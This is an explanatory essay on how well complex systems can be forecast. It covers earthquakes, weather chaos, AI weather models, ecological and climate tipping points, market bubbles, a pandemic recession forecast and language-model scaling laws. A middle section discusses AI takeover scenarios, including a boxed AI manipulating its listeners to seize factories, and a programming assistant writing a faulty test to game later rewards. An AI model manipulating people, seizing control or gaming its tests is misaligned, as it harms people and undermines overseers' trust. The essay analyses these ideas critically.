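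The rival idea, that earthquakes on a fault recur at regular intervals, did badly in its best-known test. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In the 1980s, scientists at the US Geological Survey predicted that the next would come around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. They placed instruments around the fault to record it. The earthquake came in September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning.

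### What earthquake forecasters can do

Forecasters have had far more success with earthquake rates. After a large earthquake, the number of aftershocks per day falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the earthquake, so about as many aftershocks occur between day 10 and day 100 as between day 1 and day 10. In modern statistical models, every earthquake, large or small, can trigger others according to a similar rule, and agencies use these models to publish the probability of further shocks. For longer periods, forecasters combine the history of faults with measurements of how fast the ground is moving. The US Geological Survey and its partners used this approach to estimate a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region between 2014 and 2043.

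Only about one earthquake in twenty is followed within days by a larger one nearby. The magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka in eastern Russia on 20 July 2025 was one of these. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake, one of the largest ever recorded, came nine days later. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance each time can be right on average and still be unable to tell which earthquake will be the exception. As of 2026, no method reliably predicts single large earthquakes.

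By Meehl's standard, Geller and his co-authors made a good limit claim. They named the quantity that nobody would predict, and a single reliable prediction method would have refuted them at any time in almost thirty years. Their claim is supported mainly by the long record of failed predictions, which they also cited, because the inference from criticality to unpredictability remains weak.

### The prediction horizon

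Weather forecasters know much more about how their predictions fail, because they make new ones every day and can compare them with what happened. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀ that grows at a constant rate r, so that after time t it has become e₀e^(rt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable maximum E. Setting e₀e^(rT) equal to E and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

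T = (1/r) ln(E/e₀)

If errors double every D days, then r = ln 2/D, and the formula becomes T = D log₂(E/e₀).

*Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) quotes an example from Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who helped bring chaos into the study of weather. If the initial error in temperature is 1 °C and errors double every four days, the error reaches 4 °C after eight days, which most people would tolerate. After 20 days it would be 32 °C, and the forecast would be worthless. In practice the error stops growing before then, once the forecast is no more like the real weather than a randomly chosen day from the same season.

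If forecasters measured the temperature ten times more precisely, the horizon would grow by 4 × log₂10, or about 13 days, from 8 days to 21. A further tenfold improvement would add another 13 days, although it would probably be much harder to achieve. If errors double faster, each improvement adds fewer days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors double about every 33 to 37 hours in several AI weather models. With a doubling time of 36 hours, measurements ten times as precise add only five days.

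The formula still allows a forecast of any length if the first measurement is precise enough, so this kind of chaos makes long forecasts harder but not impossible.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have such a date. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a simple series. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds double faster still. These motions affect one another, so an error in an eddy spreads to the cloud and eventually to the storm.

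A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km across in the best global models of 2024, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose such a model, supplied with perfect observations, can forecast storms for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the errors that remain are at a smaller scale, where they grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only half of seven days, and the next halving adds a quarter. Even with infinitely many halvings, the horizon is

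7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Any error, however small, then makes the forecast fail within two weeks. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which better measurements always extend the forecast.

The existence of a limit depends on each gain being smaller than the last by a fixed ratio, and its length depends heavily on that ratio. If each halving added 80% as much as the one before, the gains would add up to 35 days. Lorenz calculated limits of about an hour for single clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

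Lorenz's equations were also a considerable simplification. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that they describe a two-dimensional flow but give it an energy distribution like that of three-dimensional turbulence. When Lorenz returned to the model in 1984 and changed this distribution, weather patterns roughly 600 to 1,250 km across became predictable for about four days instead of one. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in simulations of two winter storms were largest at the largest scales from the start. They concluded that such forecasts may often fail because of errors in the large-scale pattern, even if tiny errors don't spread to larger scales.

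*The real butterfly effect* reports evidence for Lorenz's effect in simplified simulations of the atmosphere and in the records of working forecasts, at least when the initial errors are very small. Whether the exact equations of fluid flow have this property is a separate question. Palmer links it to the Millennium Prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth solutions, but solving that problem would not by itself establish how far ahead forecasters can predict ordinary weather.

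The two-week figure came about more by accident than the argument suggests. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces it to a 1966 report by a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney, which was assessing whether a costly programme of global observation was feasible. In one of three early computer models, errors did not grow at all. In another they doubled in ten days, and in the third they doubled in five. The committee relied on the five-day figure and put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. By the early 1980s, errors in a better model doubled in 2 to 2.5 days, yet two weeks remained the standard figure. Lorenz wrote in 1975 that the theory behind the decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate". In 2007 he remarked that forecasts had reached one week, which he had not expected.

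### Machine learning and the two-week limit

AI weather models have made a new kind of test possible. Most learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its present one, and make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one of these models, GraphCast, to look for starting states that lead to much better forecasts.

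The researchers ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error in ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases optimised with more precise arithmetic, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. The changes to the starting state were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

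Vonich and Hakim see this as evidence that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days. But they acknowledge that they found the starting states by using the weather the forecasts were meant to predict, and nobody knows how to find such states in advance. Errors in GraphCast double in about a day. By the formula, a forecast that stays tolerable for 30 days would therefore need a starting error roughly a billion times smaller than the tolerable one, and no weather instrument is nearly that precise.

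The adjusted starting states might also have corrected faults in GraphCast itself. The same states reduced the error four days ahead by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and instead adjusted the model to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. We therefore can't tell from a better fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

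To separate real improvement from overfitting, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Changing the starting state alone then reduced the error in the pressure pattern by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this requirement. Most of the original improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast, and the rest may partly reflect errors that the two models share. Vonich and Hakim now say that their results raise uncertainty about the earlier claim of a 30-day limit, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much is overfitting.

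AI models also lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The errors grew very rapidly at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz had argued, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. In the hourly version, tiny errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Part of this loss may arise because the hourly version needs 24 steps to cover a day and each step adds its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues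 therefore also measured error growth in a toy system with slow and fast variables. Large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly in a model trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, than in one trained on both slow and fast variables. Leaving out detail can thus make the large scale easier to predict, as long as the model learns the average effect of the missing detail.

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather well from past data alone, and one estimate put the data required at about 10³⁰ years. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain, the old estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what followed. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state leads to the next,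 which takes far less data, so the estimate did not limit prediction in general.

Beyond two weeks, forecasters can often do better by predicting the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere instead of the weather at a particular time. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only those parts and ignore fine detail. Five to six weeks ahead, it beats the leading physics-based system on several measures. This is consistent with Lorenz, because the model doesn't forecast the weather of a particular afternoon, but it shows that "weather is unpredictable beyond two weeks" is too broad a claim.

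### Chaos as a limit on AI

Minai and Arvan argue that people can't foresee what AI will do because AI is complex. Other writers argue that an AI can't foresee what people will do because people and their surroundings are complex, and they find this reassuring. Both conclusions can be true because they concern different predictions. But someone who accepts the first merely because AI is complex has the same reason to accept the second, and the two have opposite implications for how worried to be about AI.

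AI Impacts argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict from imperfect measurements. It compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Computers have shown that people were far from the best possible play in chess. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, because tiny differences in its path grow at every bounce. An AI can have a large advantage over people only at tasks with room for improvement.

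Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of dangerous factories. No intelligence could predict that chain. Chaos may also limit manipulation. According to AI Impacts, tiny differences in neural activity can grow appreciably in less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy of a brain might soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI could not find the most persuasive sentence by testing thousands on a simulated person.

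But AI Impacts also lists limits to this argument. Parts of the brain are not chaotic, and people are often predictable on average. Human fraudsters deceive people without simulating their neurons. A planner can also adjust as events unfold, which requires only short forecasts. AI Impacts makes a similar point about controlling the weather, where the controller would have to adjust its actions every day. A computer could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by choosing shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. Chaos is therefore a stronger argument against long plans fixed in advance than against an AI that keeps observing and responding.

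In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that long-range planning probably wouldn't give an AI much advantage in taking control. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they say such an AI would have to defeat people who have powerful AI tools of their own. As a forecast extends further ahead, its error grows until even the best method does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and more intelligence then brings little benefit. So they expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

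Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Those who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists about 1.0, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

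The data don't support such a strong conclusion. Leaders also need charisma, contacts and luck, and selecting people for several qualities at once lowers the average on each. AI Impacts makes a similar objection and adds that it is difficult to find good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation. It accepts that chaos makes a more intelligent planner's advantage smaller than one might expect, but sees no reason to think the advantage is close to zero. The scores also cover only the human range, and may be a poor guide to systems far outside it.

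Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The standard result concerns systems whose states stay within fixed bounds. The atmosphere is roughly such a system. Temperatures vary from day to day but remain in a familiar range, and a forecast eventually becomes no better than the long-run average. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the timescales that matter. Economies have grown for a long time without settling into a stable range, so there is no fixed average for forecasts to converge to.

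Barak answered that one can separate the future into a predictable trend and a chaotic part. Over a long period the chaotic part is noise, and a fairly simple rule captures the trend as well as anything can. Complicated strategies tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple ones should do better.

A calculation supports Kosoy on the effect of time. Suppose one company's growth rate is on average one percentage point a year higher than its rival's, and luck typically moves the difference by two points in either direction. In the first year, luck matters more than the advantage. After 50 years, the advantage has added up to 50 points, while independent good and bad years have partly cancelled out, leaving a typical effect of 2 × √50, or about 14 points. A persistent advantage in a growing system therefore becomes more important with time, even though nobody can predict a particular year.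 The calculation doesn't show that an AI would have such an advantage over people with AI tools, and Barak and Edelman's case is stronger on that point.

A different objection, from one reader of the essay, is that an AI that gains little from long plans could rely on short ones that suit its abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak had a partial answer in his reply to Kosoy, where he argued that hacking is a well-defined task, so people could train AI systems without long-term goals to do it. Defenders could then use equally capable tools, although they would have to deploy them in time and make sure the tools were safe.

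Barak and Edelman also make a prediction about goals, which relies more on training than on chaos. They expect a system trained on short tasks to pursue a long-term goal consistently only if that goal helps it with those tasks. For example, a programming assistant that earns a separate reward for each task should not tend to accept a lower reward on one task by writing a faulty test that makes later tasks easier. Critics replied that a model with almost any long-term goal would have reason to do well in training, so training would leave the goal unchanged. Both sides try to infer an AI's goals from its training, and experiments on trained models can test their inferences without settling whether the world is chaotic.

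## Forecasts of tipping points and economic shocks

Complexity scientists have also made forecasts. Their boldest idea is that a single signal could warn of sudden changes in lakes, climates and other systems with little in common. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further push abruptly moves a system into a different state. If the same signal came before most tipping points, people could watch for it without understanding how each system works.

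### Why systems slow down near a threshold

Many fish populations recover from a bad year if enough fish survive, but die out if they fall below a critical number, for example because the survivors can't find mates. Heavier fishing lowers the population's stable level and raises the critical number. When the two meet, no stable level remains and the population collapses. Shortly before that, growth only just outweighs losses after a bad year, so the population takes a long time to recover. Researchers call this slow recovery "critical slowing down".

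Slower recovery from disturbances raises both the correlation between one year and the next and the variance. Suppose a fraction ρ of this year's deviation from the stable level remains next year, and random events such as storms add a new deviation with variance s². The correlation between one year and the next is then ρ, and the variance settles at s²/(1 − ρ²). If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3s² to 5.3s², even though the storms are no worse.

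Critical slowing down is a form of universality, so researchers hoped to find it in many kinds of system. But the theory assumes pressure builds slowly. A sudden shock can push a population below its critical number long before that number meets the population's stable level, and then there may be no slowing down to detect.

### Yeast and a whole lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, looked for the signal in yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their own walls, where neighbouring cells can use the resulting sugars, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a denser one. Every day the researchers moved a small share of each population into fresh sucrose, which had the same effect as a high death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750. They first located the threshold by starting populations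 at many densities and recording which survived. At dilution factors much above 1,600, every population died out.

They then followed at least 46 populations for five days at each of several dilution factors. Closer to the threshold, the variation in density relative to its average more than quadrupled, and fluctuations stayed correlated for more than a week, up from less than two days. Some theorists had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as a third signal, but it did not change systematically. These results confirm the theory of critical slowing down. But Dai and colleagues knew where the threshold was and had many copies of the same population, whereas a forecaster usually has one system and its history.

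*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested the signal on an entire lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator of small fish. The researchers added 42 bass over two summers, and more than a thousand young bass hatched in the second. By late summer 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated. The researchers had predicted, from earlier experiments and a model calibrated to this lake, that its chlorophyll, a measure of algae, would vary more and recover more slowly during the change. Both effects appeared more than a year before the change was complete, and the neighbouring lake, which had the same weather, showed no comparable disturbance.

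This was a successful prediction made in advance, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly, measured its chlorophyll every five minutes and had a second lake for comparison. The warnings appeared after the food web had begun to change but before the shift was complete. Carpenter accepts in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

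### Ordinary lake records

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes. They first checked each lake's plant and animal plankton separately for the kind of sudden shift that the theory describes, and found it in only four of the 18 cases. Of the data series they took from the nine lakes, 44 led up to such a shift and 242 did not.

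The best method combined several series from the same lake. It classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Guessing would get 50%. The 71% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 47% to 87%. The classical method, which follows one series through a moving window, was right in 29% of cases with yearly data. A machine-learning model designed to recognise tipping points was right in about 41%. These figures probably overstate the methods' accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data for each method in whatever way worked best on the lakes that had shifted.

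One version of the machine-learning model caught 92% of the shifts in monthly data but also gave false alarms for 80% of the series that did not lead up to a shift. At those rates, it would raise about 234 alarms across all 286 series, and about 40 of them (17%) would be correct. Series chosen at random would lead up to a shift almost as often, 15% of the time.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

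The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. A collapse would severely disrupt the climate around the North Atlantic. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated a date for it. Instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average temperature change from the change in part of the northern Atlantic.

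Their method relies on how recovery slows near the most common kind of threshold. The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, and the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate. If the pressure on the system rises at a constant speed, 1/variance² therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. For example, if the variance doubled in 75 years, 1/variance² would fall to a quarter of its starting value and reach zero 25 years later.

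Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the approach to the threshold began in 1924. A straight-line fit gave a tipping date of 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole model at once, gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. The forecast was bold because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged a collapse this century very unlikely. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that none of the climate models in the panel's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse, although the panel had become less confident in that result. The date is sensitive to the choice of stand-in. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123.

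In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) applied the second method to artificial data from a system that could not tip, and it gave a tipping date every time. When they used a different record of real sea temperatures, the estimate for the Atlantic circulation moved past the year 3000. When they also changed the proxy for the circulation's strength, it moved past 4700. Once they allowed for the uncertainties in the data, the possible tipping times ranged from 2050 to never.

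Part of the problem is that ships took few measurements before the middle of the twentieth century. The record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the resulting gaps with smoothed values. As real measurements replace these, the variance rises even if the ocean is no less stable. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, had raised the same objection to warning signals that Niklas Boers reported in 2021. When they sampled climate models that had no warning signal as sparsely as the ocean had been measured, an apparent signal emerged.

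Some of the strongest critics of the predicted tipping date still accept the warning. Ben-Yami and Boers, who is one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, defend the evidence that the circulation has become less stable. They argue that gaps in the data distort the correlation between successive values much less than they distort the variance. Both also contributed to *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025).

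Other researchers have looked for a better measurement. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. By this measure, the real circulation is heading for a tipping point. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used reconstructed ocean data from the same region and estimated an average collapse date of 2050, but notes that its agreement with earlier estimates may be a coincidence.

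The standard warning signals have performed poorly in simulations, where researchers know when the collapse happens. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) found that they had no skill 200 years ahead. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) reports that variance and correlation, which are expected to rise before a collapse, fell in one well-studied simulation. Herrera-Marín's own indicator gave an alarm 77 years ahead, compared with 29 for a measure based on fresh water, but a blind test on the simulated recovery did not confirm the indicator's timing rule.

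In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. In *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report broad agreement that it will weaken, but also that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application". *Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that nobody has observed a climate tipping point caused by human activity. Forecasters therefore can't test their methods against past events, as seismologists can with earthquakes, and better statistics alone can't fix this.

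### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

Markets give quicker answers. The physicist Didier Sornette treats the end of a financial bubble as a kind of critical point. In Sornette's theory, investors copy one another, so the price rises faster than exponentially and swings up and down at ever shorter intervals. The usual formula is

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ),

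where p is the price at time t and t_c is the most likely end of the bubble. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so a good fit to an old bubble is weak evidence.

Sornette's group therefore set out to test forecasts made in advance. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), they published a digital fingerprint for each of three forecast documents, a short code that would no longer match the document if anyone changed a word. They planned a new release about every six months and promised to report failures as well as successes. The second volume (2010) covered seven bubbles and gave likely end dates for four. The third (2010) covered 27 and gave likely end dates for 25.

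The group was less strict about scoring. It aimed to beat chance, but its first report left open how to measure that. Suppose 25 bubbles were certain to end within six months, and each forecast named a two-month window. Random windows would be right about eight times, so the group would need about 13 correct forecasts to make luck an unlikely explanation. It would need more if the bubbles were connected, since one bad week can end several at once. Sealing the forecasts made the test much fairer, but doesn't show that the theory beat chance.

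### The economic complexity index

The economic complexity index, which slightly reassured the sceptic in the LessWrong dialogue, concerns growth over longer periods. A country scores highly if it exports many different products that few other countries export. Such exports are taken as evidence of a wide range of skills, which should help the country grow richer. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* quotes Wikipedia's statement that the index predicts growth 5 to 20 times as well as standard measures of governance, competitiveness and education.

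That comparison isn't independent, because Hausmann and Hidalgo, who made it with colleagues, also created the index. The ratio is also a poor guide to the index's accuracy. If education explained 1% of the differences in growth between countries, an index that explained 20 times as much would still leave 80% unexplained.

The sceptic suspected that a country's past growth would predict its future growth better than the index does. Past growth is the right benchmark, but the quoted comparison does not include it. A quick search found no refutation of the index and a favourable article from Our World in Data, a respected statistics site. These are reasons to take the index seriously, but they are not an independent test. A convincing test would compare forecasts published before the growth happened with those of a simple rule based on each country's income and recent growth. Without one, the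 index's claimed advantage adds little to the field's record.

### The Oxford forecast of the pandemic recession

The strongest economic case comes from an Oxford team that included J. Doyne Farmer, who also works with the Santa Fe Institute. On 21 May 2020 the team forecast that UK output in April to June would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) compares this forecast with the official estimate of a 22.1% fall and with other forecasts from that May.

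| Forecast | Predicted fall in output | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford team | 21.5% | 0.6 |
| Median of other institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 |

The model divides the economy into 55 industries and repeats five steps for each day.

1. Firms hire or dismiss workers, depending on whether they had too few or too many the day before.
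2. Households decide what to buy, and industries order supplies from one another.
3. Industries produce as much as they can with the workers and supplies they have.
4. If an industry can't meet all its orders, it divides its output among customers in proportion to what they ordered.
5. Industries update their stocks and pay their workers.

The results depend heavily on which supplies an industry can do without. One standard approach assumes that an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy restaurant meals, so in such a model closing restaurants would sharply reduce steel production. Another approach lets firms replace one input with another, so a steelmaker could replace missing iron with restaurant meals. The Oxford team instead used a survey that asked industry analysts whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each input. In the team's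 model, only inputs the analysts considered important could limit production.

The accuracy of the overall forecast may have been luck. Pichler and colleagues found that the model economy nearly collapsed when they combined severe shocks with fixed proportions, while small shocks and easy substitution produced too mild a recession. The average of the two rival figures, 23.3%, would also have missed by only 1.2 points. The team published its forecast more than halfway through the quarter. Forecasts for individual industries were a harder test, and they missed by about 14 percentage points on average. A revised version reduced this to 12, but it still did badly on vehicle manufacturing and air transport.

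Even so, the team made a precise forecast before the official figure existed and did much better than professional forecasters. Only one of the four questions for judging a prediction remains open, which is whether the approach succeeds in a new domain, since this was one country in one crisis. The team relied on a table of trade between 55 industries, estimates of how the pandemic would affect each of them, and the survey of their inputs, rather than on a universal law. Carpenter and colleagues similarly drew on years of experiments in the same lakes, while the general-purpose signals did poorly on lakes where researchers had only ordinary records.

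Like the work on deep networks, the Oxford forecast counts against the claim that complex systems are hard to predict. But it gives little reason to expect that researchers could use a general-purpose signal to predict sudden changes in AI abilities without detailed measurements of the systems themselves.

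## Scaling laws and sudden new abilities in language models

AI developers have detailed measurements of their own systems, and since 2020 they have used them to fit power laws that forecast how well a larger language model will predict text. Larger models have also surprised developers with new abilities, which many researchers call emergent. Power laws and emergence, two popular ideas in complexity science, have therefore been tested directly on AI.

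### Forecasting a model's average error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. During pretraining, the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The remaining error is called the model's loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

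A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. A and B determine how much error comes from too small a model and too little data, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly each kind of error shrinks. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

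Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential version of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and computing power, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a tenfold increase in computing power, they recommended making the model about five times larger and less than doubling the data.

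Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. One reason for the difference was that Kaplan's team had not matched the schedule that sets the size of training adjustments to the length of each run. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models and a larger, imaginary one.

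| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Error from limited size, A/N^a | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| Error from limited data, B/D^b | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.077 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.80 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as much data, so the two needed similar amounts of computing power. The scaling law predicts that Chinchilla will do better, because Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task.

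The prediction for the imaginary model is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted Hoffmann's data and put E at 1.82, so on their estimate no model of this kind could reach 1.80, however large. The two fits agree much better over the range of models that Hoffmann's team trained, because small errors in the constants matter more the further one extrapolates.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and came very close. They used a simpler formula, with computing power in place of N and D, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. This is far better evidence than a straight line on a plot of a network's degrees, because the researchers made a specific prediction in advance that could easily have been wrong. They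 also didn't need to understand what happens inside the model.

### Did the law break in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. All the measurements use one sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress and base shared safety standards on it.

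*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these losses by release date. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the first line by nine months would have expected a fall of less than 0.02, but the second line gives almost 0.12.

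This doesn't by itself contradict the scaling law, because the law's formula has terms for model size (N) and amount of data (D) but none for time. The two seem to conflict because the law implies that progress slows down if developers keep scaling up at a steady pace. With Hoffmann's constants, giving Chinchilla ten times as much data would lower its loss by 0.078, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.041. Testing the law would require knowing how large the models were and how much data they saw. Raschka asks for a similar plot, with computing power in place of dates.

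The history of OpenAI's models suggests that N and D did not grow steadily. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says he or she thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

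Research can change the law's constants as well as the quantities in it. Suppose better filtering makes each token as useful as four of the old ones. Replacing D with 4D in the formula is equivalent to dividing B by 4^0.28, or about 1.5. The loss falls even though N and D stay the same.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how large such gains have been. They paired training methods with public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on each pairing. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they amount to a factor of about 44. Patel and Han couldn't compare losses fairly across different training data, so they measured performance on ten relatively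 easy tests. They also warn that filtering data may help large models less.

Some improvements help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Such a method changes the exponents too, and small experiments would understate its value.

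Part of the bend might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. For example, if the average token grew from 4 characters to 4.4, an equally good model's loss per token would rise by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99. That would offset about four years of progress at the earlier rate. The new tokens could make the early part of the curve look too flat, but they can't explain a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

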